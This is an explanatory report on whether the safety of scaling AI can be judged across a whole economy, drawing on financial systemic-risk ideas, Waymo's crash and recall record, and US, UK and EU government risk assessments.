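# Can the safety of scaling AI be assessed across the whole economy, and not only sector by sector?

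## What does scaling AI sector by sector mean, and when is a whole economy safe?

Businesses and public bodies are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) across the economy, but at very different speeds. A sector is a part of the economy that produces one kind of good or service, such as banking, electricity or health care. Scaling AI in a sector means giving it more tasks, more autonomy or more users, or replacing it with a more capable model.

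Software was early to adopt AI. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classified nearly a million actions taken by AI agents (AI systems that can use tools to run code, send messages and so on). Software engineering made up almost half of the actions, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. The sample covers only one company's customers in the winter of 2025–26, and it overweights coding because a coding agent makes many small edits to finish one job. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies AI risks, says in *Navigating the uncharted* that reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI do not exist.

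Most judgements of safety are also made sector by sector. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules for general-purpose AI (models that can do many unrelated tasks) in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than the technology. Legal duties fell mainly on the firms that buy and use AI, because existing regulators already supervised those firms for other reasons. This is a sensible way to start, since a medical regulator can recognise a dangerous hospital, but that regulator has little reason to examine what hospitals have in common with banks.

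### Capability, deployment and autonomy

A model's capability is what it can do. Deployment is the model's use for some purpose in some place, and autonomy is how much it may do there without a person's approval. People often confuse these, and someone who says "the model is safe" usually doesn't specify which one they mean.

The oil company ExxonMobil ran into this problem when its staff began to build agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, its researchers Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. Reviewers start at the matching autonomy level and move down if the risk is unacceptable. At A5, the top level, the agent acts on its own within policies set by the organisation. At A3 the agent acts, but a person approves its steps or can undo them. At A1 a person starts every action, and an application that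 is still too risky needs a redesign. The company limits one of its highly capable agents, which does data engineering, to a lower level of autonomy.

Safety depends heavily on whether someone can reverse a mistake, which varies by sector. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant, though both might run on the same model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same point from the designer's side in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They show how a developer could give an agent any of five levels of autonomy without changing its model, tools or task, with the user's role ranging from operator to observer.

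AI can scale in a sector without any new model. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users), so they were still supervising it, but in a different way. A safety assessment made on the day of a model's release would miss this shift. Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. If that holds elsewhere, autonomy could rise quickly in many sectors without any technical advance.

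### From level of risk to systemic risk

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is how engineers ordinarily define a level of risk. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. For example, a 1% chance each year of losing €100 million has an expected harm of €1 million a year. This number is useful for comparing dangers within one sector, where a regulator can often treat each accident as a separate event.

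Finance needed another concept, systemic risk, because bank failures are often linked. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, gives the standard definition in *Systemic risk* (2010). It covers a disruption of financial services that comes from damage to all or part of the financial system and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy". The effect on others matters more than size, so a bank's loss on a bad investment does not meet the definition, but a collapse that stops other firms from making payments may.

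Systemic risk, a term from finance applied here to the whole economy, is the risk that a large part of the economy stops working properly, rather than one firm or sector. An economy has systemic safety when that risk is known, or at least bounded, and acceptably low. An economy can therefore lack systemic safety even while nothing is going wrong, because nobody can put an upper limit on the risk. AISI uses a similar phrase, "systemic AI safety", for a field of research. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes the subject as the risks of AI deployment "both in specific sectors and across society".

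The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. There it means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to things like health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" into the products that other firms build on the model. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists "disruptions of critical sectors" among its examples, so the legislators did have something like the financial idea in mind.

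The two definitions can still conflict. Suppose a cheap, old model schedules the staff in every hospital and freight depot in a country, and one day it fails everywhere. That could well be a systemic event under the financial definition, but it probably wouldn't count under the Act, because the danger doesn't come from the most advanced capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the Act's definition as too narrow for this kind of reason. The financial definition is more useful for assessing a whole economy because it is based on damage to the system, whatever the cause.

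### Contagion and common exposure

A failure can affect many sectors in two ways. In contagion, it spreads from one sector to another because one depends on the other. In common exposure, several sectors rely on the same thing, so one fault hits them all at once.

The BIS uses banks to illustrate both contagion and shared exposure. When the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, contagion threatened otherwise sound institutions that had payments to settle with it. A nationwide fall in house prices makes all banks lose money, even without contagion, because they all hold mortgages.

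The same distinction applies to AI. If an AI system that balances the electricity grid fails and the power goes out, hospitals and card payments stop even if their own AI is working. If the grid operator, the hospitals and the card company all use one model, a faulty update can make all three fail at the same time, even if none depends on the others. Buying from different suppliers would reduce this second risk but not remove it, since Hacker and colleagues point out that models trained on similar data can fail together. A hospital would still need a generator to keep running in a blackout.

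Evidence from banking suggests that common exposure is more dangerous than contagion. In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, a BIS working paper, Borio (2003) judged that crises spreading from a single failed institution are minor compared with those in which many institutions had taken on the same risk, such as the banking crises of the late 1980s and 1990s in Japan and the Nordic countries. Borio added that economists understood contagion reasonably well and common exposure poorly. Those crises involved lending booms, and an AI fault need not behave like one, so the ranking may not carry over. But common exposure will probably be less well understood in AI too, because an investigator can trace contagion back to its source, while a common exposure can go unnoticed in every sector at once until it causes harm.

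### Why sector results do not add up

In a speech to bank supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), Andrew Crockett, then head of the BIS, criticized the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". He thought this standard was stricter than necessary, because an economy can live with the occasional failure of one bank, and also that meeting it might not be enough for stability. A bank that tightens its lending in a recession is being prudent, but if every bank does it, the recession deepens and their loans get worse.

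Suppose each sector compares the available AI models on its own evidence and picks the one with the fewest errors. If they all pick the same model, each sector has made itself safer, but the economy now has a single point of failure.

Sector-by-sector assessment of AI is a bottom-up approach. Borio explained the contrast between bottom-up and top-down supervision using an investor's portfolio. A bottom-up supervisor limits the risk of each holding and accepts whatever total results, ignoring how the holdings move together. A top-down supervisor first decides how large a loss the whole portfolio may suffer, then limits each holding according to how much it adds to that loss.

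Suppose ten sectors each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure from any cause, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The expected number of sector failures per year is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, whether or not the failures are related. Over a thousand years, the economy would have about a hundred sector failures, even if many happened in the same year.

The bunching is where the cases part. If the sectors fail independently, the chance of three or more failures in one year is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

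P(3 or more) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ − 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.00011

The 45 is the number of ways to pick two sectors out of ten. The chance of three or more failures comes to about 0.011%, or once in almost nine thousand years. If the whole 1% instead comes from one shared cause that brings down all ten sectors, that chance is 1%, nearly ninety times higher. The table also includes an intermediate case, where half of each sector's risk comes from the shared cause and half from independent causes.

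| In any one year | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given sector fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no failure anywhere | 90.4% | 94.6% | 99% |
| Chance of three or more failures | 0.011% | 0.50% | 1% |
| Expected harm if it grows with the square of the number of failures | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

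A regulator who watches only one sector sees the same 1% in every column. Measuring that sector more carefully would not help, because the columns differ only in how failures in different sectors are related. If only a tenth of each sector's risk comes from the shared cause, the chance of three or more failures is already about 0.11%, roughly ten times the figure for independent failures.

The row for years without any failure is perhaps the most misleading. The economy with a single shared cause has the most such years, 99 in 100, compared with about 90 when failures are independent. Anyone who judged the two by their history would probably pick the wrong one as safer. Borio noticed something similar in finance, though for different reasons. The usual indicators of risk tended to look best near the peak of a boom, when the danger was greatest.

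The example assumes that each 1% includes failures caused by contagion from other sectors. But an assessor in the health sector may well count only faults in the hospitals' own systems and leave out the blackout. The sector figures are then too low, so even the expected number of failures is underestimated.

The last row of the table concerns harm. Three simultaneous failures will often do more than three times the damage of one. A hospital that loses its record system can send patients elsewhere, unless the ambulance service and the other hospitals are down too. Crockett argued on these grounds that a society should accept a lower probability of a systemic crisis than of any single bank's failure, and cited International Monetary Fund estimates that the direct costs of banking crises had passed 10% of national income in more than a dozen cases in fifteen years. If three failures did exactly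 three times the damage of one, the expected harm would be the same in every column, and a government that cared only about averages could simply add up the sector figures. If harm instead grows as the square of the number of failures, the shared cause does about nine times the expected damage of independent failures. The square is an arbitrary choice. The true curve could be steeper, and for some combinations it could be flatter, since a fault in a trading system does little harm when the exchange is already closed.

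On their own, the ten sector figures only limit the chance of three or more failures in the same year. Together they imply an average of 0.1 failures a year, and each year with three or more failures contributes at least three, so the chance of such a year cannot exceed 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 3.3%. This limit is higher than the 1% in the table because a cause that always took down exactly three sectors would reach it. The chance could also be zero, if failures never coincide. That range is very wide, and only knowledge of the links between sectors can narrow it.

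Assessing the safety of scaling AI across the whole economy therefore requires three steps, each of which can succeed or fail separately. The first is measuring safety inside each sector, using real failure rates instead of the example's invented 1%. The second is measuring the links between sectors, both the dependences that carry contagion and the models and suppliers that sectors share. The third is combining these measurements into one judgement about the economy, including how much worse it is when failures happen together.

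## How is AI safety measured inside a single sector?

Engineers usually measure the safety of an AI system in four steps. They count the harmful events and divide by the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or payments made. They compare that rate with a baseline, normally the rate at which people cause the same harm under the same conditions, and then estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. This method is most developed in transport, where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the fullest record.

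### Counts and rates

Raw counts mislead because they grow with use. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Over the same period, the company put many more cars on the road. The newspaper analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that a count that isn't adjusted for exposure mixes up how a system behaves with how widely its operator has deployed it.

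Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, but not the miles those cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies don't, so outsiders cannot tell how often their cars crash, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, complained in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. But this method cannot distinguish between two companies with the same mix of crash types, even if one company's cars crash ten times as often.

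The events counted for an AI system also have to match those counted in the baseline. Waymo gives an example from US crash data. In 2022, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving about 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

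### The rule of three

Rare harms are harder, because a system may run for a long time without causing any. Suppose it has run for n units of exposure with no harmful event. If each unit carries the same independent probability of harm, p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

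(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system with 1,000 clean runs could therefore still fail about once in every 333 runs.

The federal estimate of road deaths for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At that rate, a company's cars would have to drive about 294 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a death before the company could say, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than the average. Showing that they are half as deadly would take twice the distance. The distance also depends on which estimate is used. The National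 Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12, which lowers the requirement to 268 million miles.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which would put the company roughly at the threshold if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. However, the Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, one of them in August, after that mileage count ended. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but leaving them out would make the comparison unfair, since the human death rate also includes many crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

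Each event raises the numerator, from 3 to about 4.7 after one event and about 7.8 after three, which brings the required distance to roughly 760 million miles. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies driverless-car safety, gave a similar figure in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, saying it would take a billion miles to know how fatalities turn out. Comparing Waymo with the national rate this way is somewhat unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts people killed, while the tally of three counts Waymo's involvement, and a two-car crash that kills one person involves two vehicles. But Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

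### Waymo's record and its baseline

Injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, regardless of fault, which is 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo had about 182 injury crashes over the miles it drove, and human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance.

Luck cannot explain a gap that size. If crashes are independent, the standard deviation of a count is about its square root, here 13.5. Two standard deviations either side of 182 gives a plausible range of 155 to 209 crashes, or 0.57 to 0.77 per million miles. That is far below 3.77, so any serious doubt has to be about the baseline.

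Waymo builds its baseline for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then raises the human injury rate, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Finally, it weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be nearly useless as a baseline.

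The correction for unreported crashes is probably the adjustment most open to challenge, because it rests on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the human crash rate falls to about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's advantage drops from 82% to 74%. If the correction is wrong, it overstates Waymo's advantage a little, but the conclusion still holds.

IIHS reached a similar result independently. Its researchers reviewed crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% of 736 relevant crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it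 was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo itself reports a 90% lower rate of injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right because they cover different crashes in different years, so no single figure is enough to describe how much safer the cars are.

Some critics object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the car makes little difference to the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for people in the newest cars. Sobriety is harder to check. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their claim rate can't be calculated.

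Koopman also objects that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions. Waymo concedes that its cities get no appreciable snow. Weighting by location cannot fix this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the places already included.

The evidence on fault is more favourable to Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 reports of crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The article also describes a Waymo that stopped in a lane of US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge, for more than two minutes. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. Nothing touched the Waymo in the crash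 as described, so it would not count, and the freeway location would exclude it anyway.

### What the average left out

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. It resumed freeway trips on June 25 and had updated every car by June 29.

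The freeway construction incidents could not affect the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. Most would not have counted on any road, because entering a construction zone without hitting anything is not a crash. Federal crash data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to the news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, but Waymo's own filing lists six.

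The fix did not prevent further incidents. In early November three Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The department stressed that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem.

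Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too, and on November 19 it filed two more recalls. One covers driving in closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other covers intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand, and follows a collision in which a car lost sight of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 4,488 vehicles and eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9.

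Waymo points out that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, and they aren't banned as a class. To say whether Waymo is worse, an assessor would need to know what share of closed lanes its cars and human drivers each handle properly. The DMV acted without those rates, and it was probably right to, because people were working in those zones, the same error had recurred after a fix, and crash records would have shown the problem only after a car hit someone. When harms are rare and severe, a regulator has to count near misses too.

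### Why an update weakens old evidence

The 271.3 million miles pool many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo correctly argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. But the pooled figure describes a mix of versions, including some no longer in use.

An update can fail to fix the problem it was meant to fix. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said every car had it. Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March. An update can also break something that used to work, and the safety record from before the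 update can't show that.

A strict assessor would give a new version no credit for its predecessors' record. The human rate for crashes causing serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles in Waymo's cities. By the rule of three, the new version would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.21, or about 14 million miles, without such a crash to show that it is no worse than people. Waymo's total mileage grew by roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, nearly four million a week, so this would take about a month. The 294 million miles needed for deaths would take about a year and a half. Waymo updated its fleet in June and again between mid-September and early November, and if updates continued at that pace, each version would be replaced before it had driven enough miles to be assessed on deaths.

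A small change to how a car recognizes traffic cones probably doesn't affect most of its driving, so excluding all miles driven before the update is too strict. An assessor could instead give those miles less weight. At a tenth of the weight, 271 million old miles would count as 27 million new ones, which is plenty for judging the rate of serious injuries but far too few for deaths. Choosing the weight is difficult because it depends on how much the update changed, which the developer knows better than anyone outside the company.

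### Why a good average says little about a whole fleet

The rule of three also assumes that each mile is an independent trial. Human drivers come fairly close to that, since one driver's mistake does not lead drivers elsewhere to repeat it, but cars that share software can all make the same mistake. *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (CNN, 2024) describes two Waymo cars in Phoenix that hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and both cars mispredicted its path in the same way. The seven cars that drove between the cones on May 18 are a larger example, and a power cut in San Francisco stopped many of the company's cars at once.

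Exposure to a fault that strikes the whole fleet is better measured in days or software releases than in miles. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Assuming six years without a fault that injured people across the fleet at once, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 such faults a year, or one every two years. Driving more miles in those years would hardly have lowered the bound, because all the cars on the road on a given day would have shared the fault.

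Such a fault would also barely change the average crash rate. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause 1,000 injury crashes in one day. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year at Waymo's current rate has about 134 injury crashes a year, and the fault would add ten to that expected total, an increase of less than a tenth. In 99 years out of 100, the measured rate wouldn't rise at all. But 1,000 injury crashes in one day would overwhelm hospitals that can easily handle 134 spread over a year.

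### Health care and software

Few other uses of AI have safety data as good as the data on robotaxis. For a system that reads breast-screening X-rays, exposure is easy to measure because the clinic knows how many scans the system has read. The baseline is better than any available for driving, since a radiologist can read the same scans. Errors are harder to count. A false alarm comes to light within weeks, when a follow-up test finds nothing, but a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear, and it is counted only if someone links the diagnosis to the old scan. By then the supplier may have replaced the model.

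In many cases a person also checks the AI system's result. Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation*, judge that most AI in health care and finance still operates at lower levels of capability, which probably means that people make most of the final decisions. Safety in these cases can be measured by comparing the errors that neither the system nor the person catches with the errors a person makes working alone.

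Coding agents have the opposite problem. Their faults surface as bugs and outages, though companies mostly keep those logs private, but software has no standard unit of work like the mile. In an invented example, an agent and a programmer each finish 100 jobs. The agent makes 1,000 small changes, five of which cause a fault, and the programmer makes 100 larger changes, two of which cause a fault. The agent's fault rate is a quarter of the programmer's per change (0.5% against 2%) but two and a half times as high per job (5% against 2%). The same problem inflated software's share in Anthropic's count of agent actions. Human programmers are also a poor baseline, because companies tend to give agents different jobs from the ones they give people.

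| | Robotaxis (Waymo) | AI reading breast scans | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Crashes on public record, near misses mostly absent | Missed cancers appear late | Faults mostly in private logs |
| Exposure | Miles, which Waymo publishes voluntarily | Number of scans | No agreed unit |
| Baseline | Local human drivers, after adjustment | Radiologists on the same scans | Weak, since people do different jobs |

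These gaps matter when combining sectors, because a rate per mile can't be added to a rate per scan. Multiplying each rate by a year's exposure, meaning the miles driven or scans read, would convert both to events per year. An assessor could then add them after deciding how to weigh a crash against a missed cancer. This conversion is possible today for Waymo's injury crashes, but not for the coding agent, because there is no agreed measure of its exposure yet.

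## Have governments managed to combine sector assessments into one?

The United States made the most direct attempt to combine sector assessments. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI, part of which dealt with critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously damage the whole country. American policy sorts these systems into 16 sectors, from dams and food to banking and health care, each with at least one lead federal agency. The order required the nine lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year after that. They sent 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections, to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Within DHS, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was responsible for considering risks that cross sectors.

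The government therefore had a full set of sector assessments, all due on the same day, and an agency to combine them. It still could not produce a total, mainly because of what the assessments left out.

### Seventeen assessments, one estimate of likelihood

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, scored all 17 assessments on six activities that it considers the foundation of a risk assessment (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

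| Activity | Did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | Two in part |
| List the uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify the risks, including likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 in part, one not at all |
| Measure the level of risk | 0 | None combined likelihood with impact |
| Name remedies | 16 | One not at all |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | Seven in part, ten not at all |

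The agencies were better at describing risks than at quantifying them. Most assessments covered threats, weak points and possible impact, but only one estimated likelihood. GAO didn't name any sectors because the assessments might contain sensitive information, so outsiders don't know which sector's assessment included that estimate.

Some assessments were also vague about remedies. One mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable without stating what they were, and another listed remedies for attacks that use AI but didn't tie them to particular risks. GAO thought the missing levels of risk contributed to this, which makes sense because an agency that doesn't know which risk is largest has little basis for deciding which remedy to fund first.

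The agencies said that 90 days was too short, that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data. Most of them had also followed a DHS template that didn't cover likelihood, the level of risk or how to match remedies to risks, so even a correctly completed template would have fallen short on three of GAO's six activities.

### Why nobody could calculate a total

To get the expected harm across 17 sectors, an assessor multiplies each sector's probability of a harmful event, p, by the size of the harm, h, and adds the results:

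total expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p₁₇h₁₇

Without the probability of each failure, the harm figures give almost no information about the total expected harm. Suppose an agency estimates that a failure would cause $10 billion in harm. The sector adds $1 billion a year to the total if the chance of failure is one in ten per year, but only $1 million if it is one in ten thousand. If sixteen agencies each estimated $10 billion and left out the probability, their combined expected harm could be anywhere from zero to $160 billion a year.

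The missing numbers also make it impossible to calculate the loose limit on the probability of simultaneous failures from the earlier ten-sector example, because that requires every sector's probability. With 16 of the 17 probabilities blank, the same calculation gives no limit below 100%.

DHS improved the template in August 2024. The new version asked agencies to describe cross-sector risks, match remedies to uses of AI, and put some numbers on risks, "such as incorporating percentages or rankings". GAO judged that it still didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. Rankings wouldn't have been enough to combine the assessments, because a "medium" risk to dams can't be added to a "medium" risk to food unless the two agencies mean the same range of probabilities and losses.

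American officials had a similar problem earlier, when they tried to merge the states' lists of vital assets into a national database. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations separately. In 2007 Congress also required a classified list of the most important assets, which had 1,404 entries in May 2021, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others told the Government Accountability Office that the programme's results were of little use.

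A better template would have fixed the form of the AI assessments, but probably not their content. CISA officials told GAO that there was little historical data and that this might continue. Road transport has the best safety data of any AI use, yet Waymo has not driven far enough to establish its rate of fatal crashes. An agency required to estimate the chance of an AI failure in water treatment would have had to guess. A guess with a stated range would still have helped, because readers could have seen how much of the total depended on it. Central bank stress tests avoid this problem by assuming that the bad event happens, so they don't estimate its likelihood either.

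### What CISA produced instead

CISA carried out a cross-sector analysis, and DHS used it to write safety guidelines for infrastructure operators in April 2024. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the analysis sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. It also grouped the more than 150 beneficial uses of AI that the agencies had listed into ten categories, such as forecasting, physical security and event detection.

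Agencies found that sectors had mostly applied AI to work that was already partly automated. The most common uses involved predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data. Agencies reported less use of AI where its output was more uncertain or its logic more complex, as in simulation. Most assessments described adoption as rising. The profile shows what agencies reported in January 2024, and DHS warned that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, might change the findings in later assessments.

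In this analysis, "cross-sector" meant common to many sectors, not connecting them. Event detection, for example, could cover software that spots an unusual heart rate and software that spots a fault on a power line. Both would fall in the same category whether they came from unrelated suppliers or ran on the same model, but they would be a common exposure only if they ran on the same model. The categories also leave out contagion, since a count of uses in hospitals doesn't show how long a hospital can run without the grid. Operators could learn some good practice from the guidelines, but the guidelines don't include an estimate of the chance that several sectors would fail together.

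### After the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which required the assessments every year, on January 20, 2025, days before the second round was due. GAO's public record of its recommendation does not show whether any agency submitted a second assessment.

Another route was NSM-22, a national security memorandum of April 2024 that made CISA the national coordinator for infrastructure and required a national risk management plan every two years. CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats* called sector risk assessments "core inputs" to the 2025 plan. These assessments covered all kinds of danger, so a wider national assessment could have included AI. But in March 2025, a new order on state and local preparedness led to a pause in the memorandum's implementation while the administration reviewed the policy.

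GAO had asked DHS to fix the guidance quickly. DHS agreed and set a target of March 31, 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and the estimated completion date had moved to March 31, 2027.

The bodies that would have combined the assessments also shrank. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that CISA lost a third of its workforce in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS ended the arrangements under which companies and officials had discussed infrastructure risks in confidence since 2006. It also told federal bodies to hand most of the management of those risks to the states. The policy documents to put this into effect were still not available by March 2026, though the press had reported that the administration was considering a new framework. Congress could pass a law to restore the old system or confirm the move to the states.

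Moving the work to the states could help, because a state emergency office can look at its own hospitals, power lines and ambulance services together, which no single federal sector agency does. But if hospitals in fifty states use the same model, each state sees only its own hospitals' choice of software. Some states have also declined to contribute to the federal asset list, and several said they lacked the expertise to model the effects of infrastructure failures.

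### The UK's central register

The British government started with a central team of officials and AI experts. Its science and technology department set up this team, the Central AI Risk Function, in autumn 2023 to keep one register of AI risks for the whole government. A single team can use the same definition of likelihood for every entry, which the nine American agencies could not do.

It is hard to judge from outside whether the register works like that. The government had promised in a white paper to publish it. When a member of Parliament asked how many risks it contained, a minister gave no number but said publication would begin "from Spring 2024", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks the UK Parliament. In December 2024, after a change of government, the minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that the register "identifies individual risks" to national security,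 the economy and society (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). About publication, he said only that the government was considering how best to engage the public.

The register still existed in February 2026, when the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that it covered the full spectrum of AI risks to the UK, including loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government does publish a separate National Risk Register, which mentions AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running challenge. Jarvis did not mention any plan to publish the AI register, so the 2024 promise appears to have been unfulfilled as of that answer.

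The government has a fair reason for caution, since a detailed list of national weaknesses would help an attacker. GAO faced the same problem with the American assessments and published the scores without the names of the sectors. A similar summary of the UK register could show how many entries have a probability, and whether any describe a failure that spreads from one sector to another, without identifying the weak points. Until such a summary is published, outsiders know that the UK has a list of individual risks, but not whether anyone has worked out how those risks interact.

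### The EU assesses models

The EU's AI Act treats systemic risk as a property of individual AI models. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A July 2025 code of practice specifies four risks to look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

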